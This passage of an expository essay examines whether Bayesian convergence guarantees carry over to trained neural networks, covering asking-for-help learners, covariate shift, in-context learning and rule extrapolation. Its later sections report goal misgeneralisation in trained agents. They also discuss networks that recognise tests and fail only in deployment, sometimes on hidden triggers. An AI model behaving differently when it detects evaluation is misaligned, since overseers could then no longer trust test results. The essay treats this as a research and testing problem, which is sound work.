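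The required L depends on the prior. In our earlier example, the prior odds against a break at installation were about a billion to one. For that hypothesis alone to trigger a handover, L would have to be about 2 billion. But the bound on the agent's performance includes terms that grow as L^2 × T^(2/3) over T steps. With L at 2 billion, the bound guarantees nothing for the first 10^55 steps.

The agent also calls on mentors at random to learn from them. These calls become rarer but longer, and the share of time that mentors are in control falls slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes roughly the next hundred steps matter most, the published schedule would leave mentors in control about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps and about a quarter after a billion.

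With a Solomonoff prior, confidence in a law about all future cases can grow extremely slowly. The proof of good performance avoids this problem because the agent discounts distant rewards, so it needs to be confident only about the near future, and that confidence usually grows much sooner.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use no prior over hypotheses. Their agent asks a mentor for help when its situation is too far, by a given measure of distance, from those it has already met. They assume that what the agent learns in one situation transfers to similar ones, less reliably as the distance grows. Under this and some standard assumptions, they prove that the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both tend to zero, even when some mistakes are permanent and the agent never meets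 exactly the same situation twice.

This replaces the assumption that the truth is on a list with an assumption about similarity. The agent would ask for help with unusually heavy traffic, but it might not ask if the counts looked familiar and drivers had started turning towards the shopping centre. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of dimensions n that describe a situation grows, because the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound on the average shortfall per step drops to 0.1 after 10,000 steps if n is 1, but only after 10^22 steps if n is 10.

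### When nobody asks, or nobody can answer

A learner that asks for help when its plausible hypotheses disagree can't detect an error that they all share. For example, the learner that considered only coins with chances of 0.8 and 0.2 had odds of about 2^1200 to 1 in favor of 0.8 after 1,000 tosses of the first coin. If it uses a top set with α = 10^−14, the set contains only the 0.8 hypothesis when someone swaps the coin. The other hypothesis re-enters after about 960 more tosses, and until then the learner sees no disagreement and doesn't ask for help.

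An imitator in the same position would never recover, because it learns about the demonstrator only from the demonstrator's actions. Once its top set contains a single model, the probabilities add up to 1 and it stops asking for help. If a new operator with different habits then takes over at the junction, the imitator keeps copying the old one. It can avoid this only if its list includes a model in which the operator changes, and α is small enough to keep that model in the top set until the change happens. Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses of their results are that they require a list containing the true model (realizability) and a good choice of α. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight, but have no general method for estimating that weight.

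Even a learner that asks at the right time needs someone to answer. Suppose the city installs the controller at forty junctions, and each one asks about 1 per cent of its decisions. One operator can easily answer these questions. But when the shopping centre opens, unfamiliar traffic may reach all forty junctions at once, and the operator will receive a hundred times as many questions in the minutes when delay matters most. The theorems limit how often a learner asks over a long period, which does little to limit such peaks.

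The controller's behaviour while it waits for help also matters. In the exploding-device experiment, the game ended if the guardrail blocked every action, so an agent that refused to act lost only its future rewards. Stopping can do more harm at a junction, where turning every signal red prevents collisions for a minute or two but also traps ambulances, and impatient drivers may start to ignore the lights. Kosoy's sketch assumes that asking for help never makes safe behaviour unsafe, an assumption she said people should question. Christiano worried that many well-behaved systems might stop and wait at the same time.

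The mentor may not know what to do either. An operator who has worked only in light traffic has no more experience of a shopping Saturday than the controller does. The proofs compare the learner with its mentor, so if the mentor's habits fail under the new conditions, a learner that asks at every step will fail in the same way.

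## Do trained neural networks behave like these learners?

The learners so far keep a probability for every hypothesis and update all of these probabilities after each observation. Engineers usually build a program like the traffic controller by training a neural network, which works differently. A neural network calculates its output from its input using adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are weights that multiply an input or an intermediate result. Training starts with random parameters and measures the loss on a small batch of cases. It then changes the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces this loss fastest, and repeats with other batches. This procedure, called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), ends with a single setting of the parameters.

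Conditioning would end with a posterior over all settings, and a forecast would average their predictions. *MCMC* (2025) draws the same contrast between SGD, which looks for one good setting, and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each step to sample from the posterior. Suppose the settings that fit the training data disagree about whether a queue will clear in heavy traffic. Settings with 90 per cent of the posterior give clearance a probability near 1, and the rest give it a probability near 0. An averaging learner gives it a probability of about 0.9. A single setting gives a probability near 1 or near 0, with no sign that settings with the opposite prediction also fit the data.

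Training often penalises large weights. Its target is then the setting of the weights with the highest posterior density under a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, so training resembles the MAP predictor, which can make far more errors than an averaging learner. Alternatively, training might resemble a random draw from the posterior, with a prior that comes from the network's architecture and the distribution of its initial parameters. The network still wouldn't hedge, but an engineer could use the earlier calculations to work out what to expect before training. In this example, the engineer should give probability 0.9 to getting a network that predicts clearance.

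### Is training a draw from the posterior?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the second idea on two-label tasks using images, film reviews and other data. They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, training each one from a new random start until it labelled every training case correctly. They counted how often each complete labelling of the test set appeared. For comparison, they estimated how often the same labelling would appear among networks with random parameters that happened to fit the training data. This frequency is a Bayesian posterior probability, which they approximated with a method that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

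The two frequencies agreed closely, although the posterior probabilities of labellings that fit the training data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Both were concentrated on a few simple labellings with low error. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture explains most of why networks generalise well, while the optimiser and batch size make smaller differences. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) also found that a Bayesian calculation captured the main behaviour of SGD, and that more widely spread initial weights make complex functions more probable. An engineer who chooses that spread therefore chooses part of the prior.

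These experiments support using a posterior to predict more cases of the same kind. They provide much less evidence about changed conditions, because two networks counted as the same function if they agreed on the test set, no matter how differently they would label other inputs.

Later experiments gave conflicting results even for cases of the same kind. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) used "Guess and Check", which draws parameters at random until a network fits all the training data, and so makes one exact draw from the posterior. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that those networks generalised worse than networks trained with SGD, but that a study using a different method on much larger training sets found the opposite or no difference. The Guess and Check experiments used at most 32 training cases, because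 guessing takes too long with more.

Pakman and colleagues examined the range in between. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, nearly all limited to the values 1 and −1, and learned to classify images from 30, 300 or 600 examples. They used an algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many of the possible weight settings reached each combination of training and test accuracy. SGD's advantage over a random draw generally shrank as the training set grew. The Bayesian description therefore seems to fit better with more data, at least for small networks tested on familiar kinds of image.

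Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved results closer to the problem of deployment. Their networks reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. The table has low rank, so every row combines the same few patterns. The test measurements are at right angles to all the training ones, so fitting the training data alone does not determine the answers.

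For a broad class of networks, Guess and Check gets worse on this test as the network gets wider, until it does no better than a network drawn at random without using the data. This is probably because a very wide random network gives nearly independent answers to measurements at right angles, so conditioning on some gives almost no information about the others. Gradient descent from small initial weights still finds the low-rank table. With more depth and a suitably scaled prior, Guess and Check also improves and eventually becomes perfect, because that prior favours low-rank tables. Whether a posterior is informative about untested cases again depends on whether the prior links them to the tested ones, but gradient descent can supply a link that the prior lacks.

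In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) say that real training probably doesn't sample from the posterior. They endorse a weaker claim, that the chance of training ending in a given low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of the larger neighbourhood around it. Within a region, SGD doesn't follow the posterior. They estimated that networks that had overfitted their data occupied smaller neighbourhoods, which fits the idea that architecture favours simple functions.

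They also estimated the probability that parameters drawn at random from the initial distribution of Pythia 31M, a small language model, would give predictions that differ only slightly, on average, from the trained model's. The probability was one in 10 to the power of 360 million, which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits. If the allowance C in Bushnaq's log-loss bound were that large, the bound would permit an enormous number of errors. The estimate comes to roughly 39 bits for each of the model's 31 million parameters, while a computer usually stores a parameter in 32 bits or fewer. This number of bits is probably too high, because the method tends to underestimate the size of a neighbourhood.

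Other work finds Bayesian behaviour late in training. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant step size eventually fluctuates around a good setting, and that with a suitable step size the distribution of these fluctuations approximates a posterior. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) describe the local result as a "tempered" posterior, in which the data count for more or less than Bayes' rule prescribes, adjusted for which settings the process can reach. This adjustment matters because a learner that conditions on data can't lose a hypothesis merely by starting in the wrong place. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that training without noise can get stuck in a way that the posterior cannot.

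All this bears on whether the learner conditions on its data, as every convergence theorem in the earlier sections assumes. The theorems' guarantees don't apply to training that only roughly follows a posterior, even if the architecture can represent the truth.

### When exact averaging does worse

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that a more exact posterior often handles shifts worse than ordinary training, which may only roughly approximate a posterior. They sampled small image-recognition networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that approximates the posterior very closely. They ran 100 iterations, discarded the first ten and averaged the predictions of the rest, then compared this average with a single network trained by SGD and with an ensemble of ten such networks.

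On unaltered test images, the Bayesian average did well. On images altered by noise, blur or fog, it often did worse than a single SGD network. With a bigger network, a ResNet-20, the Bayesian average labelled 44 per cent of heavily pixelated photographs correctly, against 69 per cent for the SGD network, although it had been more than 5 percentage points better on the original photographs. On handwritten digits with added fog or brightness, one version of the average did no better than guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90 per cent. The average did best on altered digits when they were only rotated, moved or stretched.

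Pixels in the corners of the digit images are black, with value 0, in every training image. The network multiplies each of these zeros by a weight, so the weight has no effect on any training prediction, and all its values fit the data equally well. If the weight is independent of the others under the prior, its posterior therefore equals its prior, however many training images there are.

Suppose a side road at the junction stays closed throughout training, so its vehicle count is always 0. One unit in the network sums its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. The other roads contribute 1 to the total, so the unit outputs 1 in training. In the Bayesian posterior, the side road's weight still follows its prior, say a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. When the road opens and carries ten vehicles, the unit's output averages about 4.5 over the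 posterior and varies widely. Later parts of the network, which were fitted to an output near 1, then receive values quite different from those in training. By contrast, SGD with a penalty on large weights pushes the unused weight to 0 during training, so the unit still outputs 1 after the road opens.

The same thing happens when some combination of inputs is constant, even if no single input is. In an earlier example, the flow on one approach was always twice the flow on the other. The first flow minus twice the second was always 0, so training can't determine how a network should respond when it isn't. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the corresponding combination of weights keeps its prior distribution. They confirmed this in their sampled networks, and found that noise that changed such combinations of inputs damaged the sampled networks' average prediction much more than the SGD network's.

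The hypotheses include the weights that SGD found, which handle the altered images better, so realizability is not the problem. Doob's theorem does not apply because training does not identify the weights that matter after the shift. The new inputs also violate absolute continuity between training and deployment. The posterior correctly remains uncertain about those weights, but this leaves extreme responses to a pixel that was black in training as credible as they were under the prior.

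SGD's success also depends on the test. Noise in a corner pixel is unrelated to which digit the image shows, so ignoring it is right. But if traffic on the side road affects the queues, a network that gives it zero weight will be confidently wrong. The zero weight also comes mostly from the explicit penalty. Izmailov and colleagues point out that without one, the unused weights would stay at their random initial values.

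One proposed remedy is a prior that gives weights little freedom in directions where the training inputs barely varied. This improved results on most of the altered images, though the Bayesian model average still did worse than SGD on some. The prior in effect assumes that variation first seen in deployment will not matter. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* instead makes the prior depend on the input the learner must make a prediction for, so that uncertainty can grow as the input moves away from the training data. Both remedies change the prior because more training of the same kind would not fix the problem.

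The finding has held up in later work on samplers. *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) tested a new sampler whose predictions closely matched HMC's. The sampler did well on mildly altered photographs but became the least accurate method as the alterations grew stronger, and an ensemble of ordinary networks beat it at every strength. Most networks called "Bayesian" approximate the posterior less closely than this sampler does. According to *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for sampling, common approximations centre on one optimised network, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that approximations that need little compute often differ substantially from HMC. Such a network may cope with noise because it is close to an SGD solution, in which case its robustness is not evidence that Bayesian averaging protects against shifts.

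### Learning within a prompt

A language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, can also learn without changing its parameters. If its prompt contains examples of a task, it often continues the pattern. This "in-context learning" looks more like the learner of the earlier sections, since the model gives a probability for the next observation after every possible past. As we saw from Fortini and Petrone, such predictions multiply together into one measure over whole sequences, and continuing a prompt amounts to conditioning that measure on the prompt.

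Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) asked whether models learn as an exchangeable Bayesian would (*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*). Such a learner must give the next case and every later case the same probability of success, given the data so far. For example, after 15 heads in 50 tosses, Laplace's learner gives heads a probability of 16/52, or about 0.31, on the next toss and on the hundredth toss from now. Imagining the tosses in between shouldn't change this forecast on average, because imagined tosses add no information.

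Falck and colleagues call this the martingale property, but it is stronger than the one behind Lévy's law. Every coherent learner has that weaker property, which concerns a single fixed event. Here, the event changes from heads on the next toss to heads on a later one. A coherent learner that expects someone to swap the coin after toss 60 would fail the test.

Six models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, received the results of coin tosses with a fixed chance of heads, and each continued the sequence many times. The test was whether a model's continuations drifted more than those of Laplace's learner. After 50 tosses, continuations of 25 tosses mostly passed, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Continuations of 100 tosses failed more often. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a version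 written in words about patients' symptoms.

Another test measured how quickly a model's uncertainty about the coin shrinks as it sees more tosses. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than a Bayesian learner's, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few tosses. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the Bayesian learner. Falck and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done worse on the coin tests than the older GPT-3 because of their later training to follow instructions.

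They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Strictly, a failure shows that the model's measure is not exchangeable over these data, so de Finetti's theorem and Doob's theorem for independent draws do not describe it. The model could still obey the probability axioms, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not require exchangeability. A failure also doesn't show that the model sensibly allows for shifts, since the drift could be ordinary error. Small errors accumulate over long continuations, just as a constant risk of a break accumulates over many steps. The tested models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current systems.

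### Prompts that training never produced

The coin tests used prompts that fit a simple rule. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) examined prompts that broke a rule every training example had obeyed. They trained small networks on artificial languages, each defined by two rules. In one language, every string has as many a's as b's, and all the a's come first. The prompt "bbaab" violates the order, but adding one more "a" would still make the counts equal. A network "extrapolates" a rule if it keeps following that rule after the prompt has broken the other.

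No training string begins with "bbaab", so the training distribution doesn't determine how to continue it. A Bayesian learner with a wide prior would still favour some continuations over others. The prompt rules out the full language but leaves weaker hypotheses, such as "equal numbers in any order" and "any string at all". If each hypothesis spreads its probability evenly over the strings of a given length that it permits, the training string "aaabbb" is 3.2 times as probable under "equal numbers", which permits 20 six-letter strings, as under "any string at all", which permits 64. Many such strings would make the learner strongly favour "equal numbers", unless its prior was strongly against that hypothesis. Training therefore provides evidence about an input that never occurs in training, because the surviving hypotheses also made different predictions about the training strings.

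Real networks varied a great deal. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, did best on the more complex languages, including the one with equal numbers. They did badly on a simpler language in which strings start with "b" and contain an even number of a's. The table compares a transformer with two other architectures, an LSTM and Mamba, on that language. The test prompts in the last column start with "a".

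| | Loss on ordinary test strings | Even number of a's, ordinary prompts | Even number of a's, prompts that break the other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.276 | 93% | 86% |
| Mamba | 0.274 | 63% | 59% |
| Transformer | 0.277 | 39% | 45% |
| Random guessing | | 50% | 50% |

The three architectures have nearly the same loss but respond to the unfamiliar prompts very differently. Part of the gap is unrelated to unfamiliarity, since the transformer often broke the rule on ordinary prompts too. Its results also varied widely across five runs from different random starts, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points in the last column. With an average of 45 per cent, that spread means some runs followed the rule most of the time and others hardly ever did. An engineer could not have told from the loss alone which kind of network training had produced.

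Mészáros and colleagues propose a prior inspired by Solomonoff's as a standard for how a rational learner should continue such prompts. Under this standard, the learner extends the simplest theories that fit the training data. As a transformer trained on the language with equal numbers, it first learned the strings that obey the easier rule and only later narrowed them down to the full language, which suggests some preference for simple rules. But what counts as simple depends on the architecture, just as it depends on the choice of programming language in Solomonoff's prior. Since these prompts violate absolute continuity, the results bear on what happens when that condition fails and the learner has to rely on its prior.

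### Two goals that fit the same training

A network that acts can do more damage than one that continues strings if it applies its skills to the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world in an order it did not know. During training, an expert partner visited the spheres in the correct order, so following the partner and visiting the spheres in the correct order led to the same rewarded behaviour. The agent learned to follow the partner closely.

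The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always used a wrong order. The agent still navigated skilfully past obstacles, but it followed the new partner and collected repeated penalties, even though its input included them. Doing nothing would have earned about 0. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it just got stuck. Shah and colleagues reserve the term "goal misgeneralisation" for failures like the first, in which the agent keeps its skills but doesn't pursue the intended goal. They define it by behaviour, so the network need not contain any representation of a goal.

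If these two goals always recommended the same actions in training, the training record could not change the odds between them. But a learner that considered both goals possible and kept conditioning on new observations would have dropped "follow the partner" after a penalty or two. The result therefore bears on another assumption of the merging theorems, that the learner keeps updating after deployment. A fixed network that receives new observations meets this assumption only if training has taught it to update on them.

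Another of their experiments distinguishes a lack of evidence from a failure to use it. An agent earned rewards for collecting apples and penalties for colliding with monsters, and it could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained in games of 25 steps nearly always faced monsters, so they learned to collect shields. When these agents played games of 200 steps, in which trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, they kept collecting shields and collected fewer apples as a result. Their training had contained the necessary evidence, because they received rewards for apples and never for shields. But preferring shields reduced their reward only slightly in short games, and SGD reduces the average loss without eliminating every hypothesis that a few cases contradict. Agents trained in games of 100 steps experienced periods without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained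 in games of 200.

Shah and colleagues found similar behaviour within a prompt. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples in which the model asked for the values of exactly two unknowns in an arithmetic problem and then answered. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher often asked for the value of 6 first. The examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something before answering", but the prompt's instructions favoured the first.

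*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) varied how often training games distinguished the intended goal from a substitute. In nearly all cases, the trained agents did well in games where the two goals agreed. In games that separated the goals, agents that did poorly on the intended goal did well on the substitute, even though the researchers had never rewarded it. These games are small and can't show how often this happens in large systems.

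*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as ambiguous between two goals if, in every training environment, exactly the same policies are best for both. It proves that ambiguous training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in new environments. The proof doesn't establish how likely this failure is. That depends on which goal the architecture and training method favour, which is again a question about priors.

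### When a network can recognise a test

A network can also behave well in every test and badly in use if its input reveals whether it is being tested. Suppose a network correctly classifies 80 per cent of test inputs and 80 per cent of deployment inputs, and fails exactly when it classifies an input as deployment. It will fail in 20 per cent of tests and 80 per cent of deployment cases. If it classifies 99.9 per cent of each type correctly, it will fail in about one test in a thousand.

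A network can classify inputs without its other behaviour depending on the classification. A driver who recognises an examiner in the passenger seat may drive just as carefully alone. To predict failure from recognition, an engineer needs a reason to think that the network behaves differently because of what it recognises. A perfect test record can't settle this, for the same reason that a long run of successes couldn't rule out the hypothesis "breaks at deployment".

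A network that seems unable to recognise tests may still behave differently in deployment. If no procedure could classify inputs as test or deployment with more than 52 per cent accuracy, the failure rates in the two settings could differ by at most 4 percentage points, because a larger difference would itself be a way to classify them. But a network that classifies only 52 per cent correctly when asked might still respond to a difference that its answers don't reflect. A rule such as "fail only after reading that someone has factored RSA-2048" would cause no failures in tests. If the system has a memory, the comparison also has to cover whole histories of inputs, because many weak clues can together make it nearly certain which setting the system is in.

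These points bear on exchangeability between tests and deployment, which justified the estimate of 1/n for a predictor that had passed n synthetic trials. Engineers can test the effect of a particular clue by giving the network the same tasks with and without it. If the failure rate changes, earlier tests that contained the clue were a poor guide to deployment. If it stays the same, they have ruled out a large effect of that clue on those tasks, but clues they haven't thought of could still have one.
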